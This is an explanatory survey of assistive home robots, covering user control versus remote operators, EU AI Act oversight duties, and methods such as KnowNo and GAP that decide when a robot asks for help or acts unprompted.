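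People who want to steer a robot may also not steer it well. In the medication scenario, someone recovering from an operation drives a robot to the right bottle, and a person who is drowsy or in pain could easily pick the wrong one. Some participants ranked the user-driven robot lower because they doubted their own skill. Ruth, who has one weak hand, might be safer with a robot that finds the bottle and reads her the label before handing it over, but the survey didn't include a mixed option like this.

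Trust in the operator added 1.250 to the agency score, which raises the remote-operator robot from 1.4 to 2.6, level with the user-programmed one. This estimate is rough because the researchers inferred trust from open answers, so someone who trusted operators but did not mention it counted as not trusting them. In the middle pair of scenarios, about a fifth of participants mentioned distrusting third parties, and all of them preferred the user-programmed robot to the remote-operator one.

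The researchers recruited all 21 participants through an American university. All were between 18 and 34, and 18 were women. They were imagining robots they had never used. The researchers call for studies with disabled people, for whom driving the robot may be tiring or impossible. The broad finding that people want different arrangements for different chores is the most likely to hold up. The exact scores, and especially the order of the lowest two, deserve little weight.

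### Deciding in advance

A robot usually defers by stopping to ask a person just before it acts. Programming lets the person decide in advance. When Ruth shows the robot where her letters go, it can later put them there without asking her, which increases both its autonomy and hers.

It also saves effort. *Towards Natural Language Environment* points out that a person who leads every task has to keep instructing the robot, which is tiring and slow. Suppose that answering a question causes Ruth 2 units of trouble, as in the earlier example, and giving a demonstration causes 30. After fifteen repetitions, the demonstration has saved her as much trouble as it caused, if her answer would have been the same every time.

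That condition often fails. Suppose that Ruth teaches the robot in March to bring one tablet from the white bottle each morning. In May her doctor changes the dose, and the pharmacy sends stronger tablets in an identical white bottle. The robot does what she taught it and brings her too much medicine. A parent who shows a robot which biscuits are safe for an allergic child faces the same problem if the manufacturer changes the recipe. A demonstration records what someone did but usually not why, and the robot would need to know why to recognize that the instruction no longer applies.

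People also change their minds. If Ruth taught the robot to clear the table at two o'clock, but today she is still doing her crossword there, following the old instruction goes against what she wants now. A user can settle the routine part of a chore in advance, but someone still has to notice when a day is different.

Designers can reduce the problem by making medication instructions expire after a month or whenever a prescription changes, and by having the robot ask again if the scene looks different from the demonstration. A visual check would catch a bottle that someone had moved, but not stronger tablets in the same kind of bottle. The override in the survey helps only if the user is watching. These gaps hardly matter for low-stakes chores, so programming is much better suited to handling mail than handling medication.

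### The stranger at the controls

Home robots on sale or on trial in 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on remote operators, mainly because they still fail often. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, tested its robots on chores such as making beds and folding towels in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An operator can correct many of the failures, and each correction also produces training data for the software.

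The American company 1X announced a humanoid called NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Owners can schedule a human operator, called a "1X Expert", to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't know, according to Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) in *NEO Home Robot*. 1X describes NEO as working autonomously by default, but Fortune (2025) reported that it did none of its tasks autonomously in an early test by a Wall Street Journal reporter. Even with a person steering, it took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The factory's first robots went to 1X's own employees, so there is little evidence yet from paying owners.

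Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells cleaning visits instead of robots. It opened the service in July 2026 at $30 an hour. By November it was charging $60 for a weekly visit with two robots, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). An operator is on duty throughout, and can let the robot work alone, then take back control. The robot and operator divide the work roughly by difficulty. The robot can vacuum and mop by itself, but Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which relays a Reuters report, lists loading the dishwasher, changing sheets and scrubbing the bath as jobs that need the operator.

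Weave, another American company, uses operators for much shorter periods. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes how a specialist takes over for five to ten seconds when the laundry-folding robot Isaac 0 encounters a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix. Weave's newer chore robot, Isaac 1, is also autonomous by default, and Fox News reports that people may help remotely when a task requires it.

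In all these cases the robot defers to someone other than the user. Whether this respects the user depends on which decisions the operator makes. If Isaac 0 can't find the sleeve of a jumper, the operator supplies a skill that the robot lacks, and most users would not want to be asked about it. The operator can also see the newspaper on Ruth's floor more clearly than the robot can, but is no better able to tell whether she has finished the crossword. An operator who decided what to do with the newspaper would be a stranger guessing at her wishes.

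If the equipment allowed it, an operator could ask her. Tau has disabled the microphones on its robots to protect customers' privacy, so the operator can speak to the customer but can't hear the reply, as KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) reports from the company's website. Menow's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients* reports that anyone present may ask Tau to stop the session. But the operator wouldn't hear a spoken "stop" through the robot, so someone who can't easily gesture or use a phone would depend on another person to pass it on. A microphone that a disabled user could switch on would probably do more for her autonomy than this form of privacy does.

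Much of the user's control therefore has to come before the session. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer includes those rooms when booking, and the customer can mark other rooms or objects as off limits. NEO's owner chooses the time and then has to admit the expert by voice or phone, and coloured rings on the robot's head show when a person is operating it. SMARTmania reports that 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but points out that blurring faces does not hide letters on the table. If NEO is barred from the bathroom, it also can't clean there by itself. These rules resemble user programming and have the same weakness when something unexpected happens during a visit.

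They do make NEO's expert much less intrusive than the operator in Yang and colleagues' survey, who could log in at any time, so the survey's score of 1.4 may be too pessimistic for NEO. The owner can also drive NEO with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, according to 1X. The company therefore offers three of the survey's four arrangements. Its product pages do not describe the fourth, teaching by the owner, which preserved the most agency when a robot acts alone. The company's experts teach NEO instead.

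Defenders of remote operation compare it with letting a cleaner or a plumber into the house, an argument that BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* sets against the fear of hackers. The comparison is partly fair, since people leave many small decisions to a cleaner. But a cleaner can hear an objection, a regular one learns the household's habits, and cleaners don't normally record their visits. Tau requires customers to accept video recording and trains its software on the footage. It will delete a customer's video on request, but it can't remove the video's effect on software already trained. PC Gamer reported that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, spoke in 2025 of a "social contract" under which buyers supply data, though SMARTmania says that owners may now refuse. Accepting an hour's help with the laundry doesn't by itself mean consenting to recording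 and training, and someone who depends on the help can't easily refuse these terms.

Remote operators may remain even as the robots improve. According to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich expects remote operation never to disappear, partly because owners will want to use the robot as a body when they are elsewhere. This use could matter more than housework to a person who can't leave home.

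### What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the manufacturer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must fit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

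- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it has produced;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Many assistive robots will fall outside these duties. An AI system covered by product law is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. A robot that its maker sells to compensate for a disability can count as a medical device, and the riskier classes of device need such a check. Makers certify devices in the lowest class themselves, so AI in those devices is not high-risk by this route. A few uses are high-risk in any product. One is inferring emotions from faces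 or voices, so a companion robot that tries to detect sadness could be high-risk.

General household robots come under machinery law instead. The Act originally applied directly to some machinery too, so the two sets of rules overlapped. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed this. Under the political agreement behind it, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. A chore robot like NEO would then be subject to oversight duties only as the Commission writes them into those rules. Different rules could apply to the same hardware depending on whether its maker advertises it for tidying or for helping disabled people.

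The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as reading emotions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. No assistive robot therefore has to comply with Article 14 yet.

When the duties do apply, they will not necessarily put the user in charge. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as a care agency, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone using a robot privately at home does not have this duty, although the manufacturer must still build in the means of oversight. Article 14 does not require the overseer to be the person the robot serves, so a trained operator could probably do the job from a distant office. That operator might well stop the robot from hurting Ruth but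 still let it throw away her crossword.

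## A robot that asks for help when its plan is uncertain

A robot can consult Ruth about her crossword only if its software detects that the right action is uncertain. Many newer robots plan with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The model can turn "clear the table" into a series of steps that nobody programmed, but it sometimes assigns high confidence to a wrong plan. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a correction called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". Whoever sets up the robot chooses how often it may fail, and a statistical test on past cases then determines when it must ask a person.

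### From a request to a question

KnowNo gives the language model a written description of the scene, the user's request and a few examples from other scenes. The model proposes four next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth choice, E, for an action that isn't on the list, and presents all five to the model as a multiple-choice question. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the probabilities of the letters A to E can serve as the model's confidence in each choice. Scoring the full sentences that describe the actions works less well, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities however good the action is.

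Next, the software discards every action whose confidence is below a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to pick one. If the person picks E, they tell the robot what to do instead. If the right action is missing, they stop the robot.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the confidence the model gave to the right answer in past cases. The method works even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, though a poor model makes the robot ask for help more often.

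### Setting the cut-off with 19 past cases

Suppose that a team collects 19 past requests and records the right action for each. The error score of a request is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right action. A score of 0.05 means that the model was nearly certain of the right action, and a score of 0.90 means that it mostly favoured others. Here are 19 invented scores in order of size:

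0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.43, 0.50, 0.58, 0.67, **0.76**, 0.93

With *N* past cases and an error allowance of *ε*, the method takes the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. For 19 cases and an allowance of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.76, so the software keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

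If the next request comes from the same source as the other 19, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. In the first 18 places, the score is no larger than 0.76 and the right action passes the cut-off, which happens 18 times in 20, or 90% of the time.

Now Ruth says, "Put the bowl in the microwave." A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Ren and colleagues use this example, but the confidence values below are invented.

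| Action | After "the bowl" | After "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| C. Put the plastic bowl in the oven | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| D. Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E. Something else | 0.03 | 0.02 |

After the first request, A and B both exceed 0.24, so the robot asks which bowl she means. After the second, only A does, so the robot goes ahead.

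A smaller error allowance makes the robot ask more often. At 5%, the method uses the 19th smallest score, 0.93, so the cut-off falls to 0.07 and the robot would also ask Ruth whether she wants the plastic bowl in the oven. At 4%, the formula requires the 20th smallest score, but there are only 19, so the software has to keep every action as an option and ask every time. An allowance of 1% requires at least 99 past cases.

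### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over new requests and over all the sets of 19 past cases that the team might have collected. The true rate for the set it did collect may be lower. For about one set in a hundred, it would be 70% or lower. With 400 past cases, about one set in a hundred would give a rate of about 86% or lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 and made the cut-off slightly stricter so that their target would hold for 99% of such sets.

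The average error rate is a poor guide to the error rate on any one kind of task. Suppose that 95% of Ruth's requests concern tidying and 5% concern medication. A robot that gets 8% of the tidying and 48% of the medication wrong has an overall error rate of 10%, which meets its target. A multi-task robot could therefore have a valid guarantee and still be dangerous at the job that matters most.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to a new home or a new task, because the argument about the 20 places works only if the next request resembles the past ones. A cut-off that a team set in a laboratory kitchen may fail in Ruth's kitchen, and one that worked in hers may fail after her daughter rearranges the cupboards. The guarantee would certainly not cover a robot that acts without a request.

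Ren and colleagues note that the method also assumes the written description contains the relevant objects, the robot can carry out the action it chooses, and the person answers correctly. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the robot may never consider it.

### The first results

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with two real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food to match a simulated person's preferences, and the language model had only partial information about those preferences. In the other, a wheeled robot with an arm picked up and disposed of things in an office kitchen in response to requests, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that selected actions in order of likelihood until their confidences added up to a set total. They tuned that total so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

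| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

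Asking clearly helped, and KnowNo met its targets for choosing a plan while asking fewer questions than the simpler method. But it still asked in most trials. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the language models of 2023 were much weaker than today's and a better model should need to ask less. When the researchers replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the answers D and E, the kitchen planner still met its target but asked 86% of the time.

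In the kitchen trials, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The 11-point gap presumably reflects correct plans that the robot failed to carry out, a second problem that better language models won't necessarily solve.

### Asking fewer unnecessary questions

Ruth's request about the bowl arguably needed no question, since nobody should put a metal bowl in a microwave. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to make a planner account for such facts before it scores its options. They gave a language model 400 example tasks with the actions people had judged valid, and had it explain why each action was valid. For a new request, the software finds the three most similar examples and gives the model their explanations. It can then either apply conformal prediction, as KnowNo does, or have the model name the valid actions.

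The researchers tested both versions with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 written household scenarios, many of which involved a safety hazard. They set a target success rate of 85% for conformal prediction.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, with conformal prediction | Introspective, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action among those kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked when the request was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
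| Wrong when it was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Certain of an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

KnowNo asked for help with half of the clear requests, which would annoy users. You can't tell this from its help rate alone, because a good robot should also ask often when many requests are ambiguous. The best version in the table asked more often than the middle one, but only about requests that needed clarification.

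The fourth row is more worrying because KnowNo was wrong more than a third of the time when it was certain enough to act alone, even though it came within half a point of its 85% target. Both can be true because the target counts a question as a success if the right action is among the choices. An 85% target allows the robot to fail on 15% of all requests. If it asks about 77.5% of requests and all its failures are among the 22.5% it handles alone, it would get two thirds of those wrong and still meet the target. For someone who cannot easily step in, the error rate when the robot acts alone matters more than the overall rate.

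The version without conformal prediction did best on nearly every measure, but it has no guarantee. It also used explanations of examples that resembled the test cases, so it might do worse in an unfamiliar home. The methods differed in unsafe actions by only one or two scenarios in 200, too few to rank them on safety.

Training the model with the cut-off in mind can also reduce questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model on 4,000 tasks in a simulated grid, such as finding a yellow ball and putting it next to a red key. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving high confidence to the right action. Their training also penalises it when both the right action and the highest-scoring alternative pass the cut-off, because the robot would then ask for help.

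With a target success rate of 95%, a planner trained the ordinary way asked for help at 12.7% of steps, and the new training reduced this to 9.7%. The proportional reduction was larger with a target of 85% (from 3.7% to 1.0%) and smaller with a target of 96% (from 14.4% to 13.3%). In 80 tasks on a different grid with new objects, the rate fell from 11.7% to 6%. Success stayed above the target there, although the guarantee no longer applied.

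The planner asked for help at 9.7% of steps, which meant at least one question in about half of its tasks. The rate per step therefore understates the burden. The tasks were also very simple, with six possible actions such as turning left or picking something up.

### An unclear request and a robot that lacks the skill

KnowNo handles doubt about what a person wants, but not about whether the robot can do it, because it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. For example, if Ruth asks for "the blue cup" and there are two, she can tell the robot which one she means. But no answer from her will help if there is only one blue cup and the robot's gripper keeps slipping off it.

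*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that generates ten candidate movements and uses a learned simulator to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, describes the outcomes in words. The robot then considers which outcome fits the request, with "none of them" as another possible answer, and uses conformal prediction to keep the answers that may be correct. If only one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several answers remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of them" remains, it asks someone to take the controls and correct the movement, and it learns from the correction.

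The system also considers what the user may have left unsaid. In one test, the robot was told to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all ten candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole, a model that judges them directly tends to choose that hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model first list possible meanings, including that the user is left-handed, and then judge how well each outcome fits each meaning. This helps the model give proper weight to the possibility that none of the movements is right.

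When instructions in a cup-moving task were unclear, asking for help raised the success rate by a further 15% over a version that used the same predictions without calibration, though this result comes from only 20 trials. The robot also needed less correction. In the cup task, people intervened during 6% of an average attempt, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for correction whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. In the block task, the corresponding figures were 5%, 6% and 26%.

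In these figures, a spoken answer counts as one step of intervention, on the grounds that talking is easier than moving the robot's arm. For Ruth, whose speech is slow, an answer may take much more effort. In an attempt of 100 steps, 5% and 6% differ by one step, so counting each answer as slightly more effort could remove the advantage in the block task. But the comparison doesn't include the effort of watching a robot continuously, which would also tire her. If she can't correct the movement by hand, the robot's third response would have to go to a carer or a remote operator.

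Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, divide uncertainty further by estimating how clear the request is, how familiar the task is and how likely the plan is to succeed. To measure familiarity, they train one neural network to imitate another's outputs on known tasks. It imitates poorly on tasks unlike the known ones, so a large mismatch indicates an unfamiliar task. They combine the three estimates into one uncertainty score, which matched actual success more closely than KnowNo's confidence did in kitchen and tabletop tests. It would be better to keep the estimates separate when deciding what to do, though, because asking the user can clarify a request but can't fix a weak grip.

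### Robots that estimate their own chances

A robot can use records of its past actions to predict how well it will perform a task. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, had a wheeled robot with an arm record how often each of its actions succeeded, under what conditions, and how long it took. Before a task, the robot simulates the steps many times, drawing each outcome from these records. It can then report its chance of success, the step most likely to fail, and how long the task is expected to take.

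The simulation takes longer than multiplying the success rates of the steps, but it accounts for errors that cause a failure only at a later step. For example, if a tray slips out of the gripper, the robot can still drive to the next table, and the task fails only when it tries to put the tray down.

The researchers compared 15 simulated runs of two tasks with 15 real ones. For fetching a large gear, the robot correctly predicted its success rate and the step most likely to fail, which was picking up the gear. Its predictions for a longer assembly task were less accurate. At the end of one or more real runs, its software couldn't find a path for the arm to grasp the finished tray. This failure hadn't happened during training, so the simulation didn't include it. The accuracy of such predictions depends on the robot's experience, and a robot that has just arrived in Ruth's home has no experience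 with her cupboards.

In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (2024), Thierauf, Law and colleagues used similar records to help a robot recover from faults. The robot keeps separate records for different conditions, such as normal operation and a jammed gripper. When its gripper unexpectedly fails to close, it switches to the records for a jam and predicts that other grasps will fail too, without trying them. When told to pick up a tray, it says that it doesn't think it can, but that it can scoop the tray up instead, and then does so.

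Twenty people watched videos of five responses to the jam and rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to rely on the robot.

| Robot's response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fails and says nothing | 2.33 |
| Fails and says that it can't do it | 2.73 |
| Fails and explains that the gripper is jammed | 3.82 |
| Says beforehand that it can't, then scoops when told to | 4.01 |
| Says beforehand that it can't, then scoops unasked | 4.53 |

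The last three robots earned significantly more trust than the first two, but the differences among those three weren't significant. The last two robots also got the tray, so people may have trusted them for succeeding rather than for being candid. The second and third robots make a fairer comparison because both failed, and the third, which gave a reason, earned significantly more trust.

When participants ranked the robots directly, they preferred the one that found its own alternative. Lifting a tray with a jammed gripper is an easy case for initiative, because people rarely mind how a robot does it. But Ruth might well mind if a robot that couldn't handle her favourite mug brought her tea in a plastic beaker.

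In another of their demonstrations, a robot given an unclear request to pick a gear chose the small one because it estimated an 83% chance of success with that gear and 77% with the large one. This is sensible if the gears are interchangeable. But if Ruth asked for a cardigan, a robot following the same rule would bring her whichever one was easiest to grip, even if she wanted a different one.

### Checking whole attempts

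Most tasks have many steps, so a small error rate at each step adds up. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the task succeeds only about 60% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that this calculation can be wrong because one mistake often makes the next more likely. Accurate confidence at each step therefore doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. KnowNo allows for this by giving each past task the error score of its worst step.

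*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a system calibrated on the outcomes of complete attempts. A vision-language-action model turns camera pictures and an instruction directly into movements, so it produces no written list of options to score. R2-VLA adds a component that estimates how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks an expert for the movement.

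To set the threshold, the researchers try many values and run complete tasks with each. Suppose the robot is allowed to fail 20% of the time, and with one threshold it fails only 10 times in 100 attempts. If its true failure rate were 20%, the chance of 10 or fewer failures would be about 0.6%. The researchers accept a threshold only if this chance is very small, and the more thresholds they try, the smaller it must be. They then choose the accepted threshold with which the robot asks for help least often.

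In simulated tests, three robot models had average success rates 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher with help than without it, and R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 settings. For one model, the success rate was 72.0% when the robot asked at well-chosen moments, 65.5% when it asked equally often at random, and 62.8% when it never asked.

The models needed a lot of help, however. On average, the three models requested it at 21%, 33% and 49% of decision points. On the longest tasks, one model requested help at 66% of decision points and succeeded in only 43% of attempts, which met the target of 40%. The expert providing the help was another computer program. A person in that role could tire, and supplying two thirds of the movements would mean controlling the robot for most of the task.

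R2-VLA stores the expert's corrections for later use, and over several rounds it succeeded more often and asked for help less often. But each time its memory changes, it needs a new set of trial runs to restore the guarantee. These runs are easy to do in simulation, but few people would want a robot doing them, and sometimes failing, in their kitchen.

### When errors differ in cost

KnowNo's cut-off depends on how often the robot is allowed to be wrong, not on how bad a particular mistake would be. Suppose Ruth asks for her tablets, and the model gives 0.80 to the white bottle, 0.12 to the brown one and very little to anything else. With the cut-off of 0.24 from the worked example, only the white bottle passes, so the robot fetches it. Under the act-or-ask rule, with the first section's invented values for medication, the robot would ask unless it was 96.7% sure.

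If the confidences were 0.30, 0.23, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12, the white bottle would again be the only option to pass, and the robot would act on even weaker evidence. The guarantee would still hold because it is an average over all cases, and cases like this may be rare.

The designers could set a separate error allowance for each kind of task, perhaps 20% for tidying and 1% for medication. But the 1% allowance would require data from at least 99 past medication requests, and the software would have to recognise every medication request. It might be better for the robot to decide whether to ask based on the stakes, then use conformal prediction to choose which options to offer.

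Both approaches still rely on some measure of confidence, and a model can be confident but wrong. Before Wang and colleagues trained their small model, it gave high confidence to a wrong action in every problem they checked. Conformal prediction compensated by making it ask for help at every step, which kept the user safe but made the robot useless. Lin and colleagues tested software agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in a task. A robot may need a stricter threshold after an hour of tidying than when it starts.

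### The person who has to answer

If Ruth makes 30 requests a day and the robot asks for help with 67% of them, as KnowNo did in the kitchen, she has to answer about 20 questions. At ten seconds each, this is a nuisance. Someone who spells out answers with a head-operated switch and needs a minute for each would spend 20 minutes a day answering, on top of making the requests.

KnowNo is designed to minimise the average number of actions it keeps, which is different from the number of questions it asks. A robot that always offers two choices keeps two actions on average. A robot that keeps one action and acts alone half the time, and offers three choices the other half, has the same average but asks half as often. Which is better depends on the person. Someone who finds speech tiring may prefer fewer questions, while someone with a poor memory may find three spoken choices hard to compare.

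Tired people also make mistakes. If Ruth answered one question in ten wrongly, the success rate of a robot that asked for help with 67% of her requests would fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. Some wrong answers would be dangerous, because a robot that offers an unsafe option, such as the metal bowl, relies on a sleepy person to reject it. In Liang and colleagues' test, 7% of the sets of actions that KnowNo kept included an unsafe one, compared with 3% for introspective planning with conformal prediction and 0.5% for introspective planning without it.

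Collecting the calibration cases also takes effort. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could do this at home, with the user stating what they wanted each time. Labelling 400 cases took the researchers an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps. It would take Ruth far longer, and she might have to repeat it after a change in her home or health. A manufacturer could supply cases from other homes, but the guarantee would apply to those homes and not necessarily to hers.

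One promising approach limits how many questions a robot may ask. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies this to robots that must work out which object a person means. In simulated tests, its methods identified objects more accurately than KnowNo at every question limit. One version compares the objects in a picture with each other and does especially well with very few questions, but it considers only the five most likely objects. The other judges each object separately, which takes slightly more questions but can find an object outside the top five.

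Ruth could set such a limit herself, and lower it on bad days. The robot would then have to weigh each question against those it might need to ask later. If it had two questions left for the evening, it should probably save them for the tablets and leave the newspaper on the floor until morning.

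## A home robot that acts without being asked

A robot that asks Ruth only about her tablets could still tidy away the newspaper without asking. This would be unprompted action, which is help given without a stated goal. KnowNo and the planners that followed it start from a request, so they can assume the user wants something. A robot that acts unprompted also has to guess whether the user wants help.

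### Why not wait to be told?

Giving instructions is work. Even if a robot does all the physical work, someone has to notice that the plants are dry, decide to water them now, and tell the robot. *Robots That Take Initiative*, by Maithili Patel and Sonia Chernova, draws on studies of domestic work that describe the ideal helper as someone who sees what is needed and does it without being asked. It also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching over one that needed constant instruction.

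Some people are also reluctant to ask for help, but this is a weaker argument for initiative because the reluctance may come partly from not wanting to trouble another person. Some participants in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) expected to ask sooner and more often if the helper were a robot.

### Levels of initiative

Patel and Chernova distinguish three levels of initiative by what the robot has to work out. At the lowest level, the robot knows both the goal and how the person will pursue it, as on a production line. At the middle level, it knows only the goal. If Ruth has said she is making soup, for example, it has to work out whether she will fetch the pan or the carrots first. At the highest level, nobody has told it anything, and it has to infer from what Ruth did on earlier days that she will probably want soup.

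The levels measure how much information a robot lacks, not how boldly it acts, so a robot at the highest level could still ask before touching anything. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a robot that would be at the lowest level, because it knows a person's task and how she plans, yet it helps her without being asked. She is searching a building for a medical kit and isn't expecting any help. The robot puts the kit in its wagon, shows her what the wagon contains and leaves the kit in a room where she can collect it.

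Showing her the wagon matters because otherwise she would keep searching. Kulkarni and colleagues require that unrequested help reduce the person's effort and that she be able to recognise it as help. The robot must count the time she spends waiting for it as part of that effort. If Ruth's robot puts her glasses beside the armchair without telling her, she may still walk to the bedroom to look for them.

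### Measuring help

Patel and Chernova measure help as the value gained minus the cost added, compared with what would have happened without the robot. Suppose that breakfast is worth 20 units to Ruth and takes six trips across the kitchen, each of which costs her 2. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What happens | Value | Cost to Ruth | Value minus cost | Robot's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 20 | 12 | 8 | – |
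| The robot saves her three trips | 20 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| It saves three trips, and she uses one to water the plants (worth 5) | 25 | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| It brings three wrong things, and she puts them back | 20 | 18 | 2 | −6 |

Costs can include how much a person likes or dislikes a task, so a trip that Ruth enjoys may have a very low cost. But the measure has no separate term for permission, so unless someone counts her annoyance as a cost, a robot could score well by doing jobs she had told it not to do.

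### How GAP chooses a move

Patel and Chernova built a system called GAP, short for grounding, anticipation and planning. Its only information is a log of which object moved where and when, such as a bowl going from the cupboard to the table at ten past eight.

A language model reads each day's log, groups the moves by goal, and names each goal. If the resident starts eating oatmeal on some mornings, it can rename "cereal for breakfast" to "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It may leave out a stray move, such as someone putting away the remote control during the meal. For each goal, GAP then records the usual steps, how often one follows another, and when they happen.

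During the day, GAP keeps 1,000 guesses about what the resident is doing, each with up to three goals under way. When the resident moves a spoon to the table, GAP gives more weight to the guesses that include breakfast. A separate neural network uses the sequence of past goals to predict which goal comes next and when it will start.

GAP then lists moves that might help and drops those with a confidence below 10%. It marks down a move if an earlier step with the same object has not been done, if the move would come too early, or if the resident has tended to reject it. The 10% threshold is only a minimum. In the main experiment, 62% of GAP's moves towards a current goal were right, as were 53% of its preparations for a later one.

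When the resident reverses a move, GAP becomes less likely to repeat it that day and lowers its longer-term estimate of how welcome the object is in that place. It also adjusts the limit on how far ahead it acts, which starts at 30 minutes, rises by about 1.7 minutes after each success and falls by about 3.3 after each rejection. These adjustments balance when a third of the moves fail, so the designers accepted roughly one failure for every two successes, a rate that might be tolerable for spoons but not for Ruth's letters.

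### When the resident reacts

Researchers usually test such systems offline by checking their predictions against a recording of someone's routine, but a recorded person can't react to the robot. Patel and Chernova instead put the robot in three simulated households for several weeks, with a language model playing a resident who could leave the robot's moves alone, reverse them or redirect them.

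The researchers first tested two earlier methods. SLaTe-PRO predicts which objects will move next, and STREAK is designed to keep learning as a household's habits change. Each method received an F1 score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of the robot's moves that were right with the share of the resident's moves that the robot took over. On recorded data, SLaTe-PRO scored 0.63 and STREAK 0.68. With a resident who reacted, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002.

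The next table adds GAP, a plain language model that predicted useful moves, and an all-knowing robot that could see the resident's plans. "Net moves saved" means the moves the resident no longer had to make, minus the extra ones needed to reverse the robot's mistakes. A disturbed move is one the resident still made but had to change because the robot had put the object somewhere unexpected. Both are percentages of the moves the resident would have made alone.

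| Robot | Net moves saved | Moves disturbed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.22 |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 0.002 |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 0.08 |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 0.39 |
| All-knowing robot | 44.4% | 8.2% | 0.62 |

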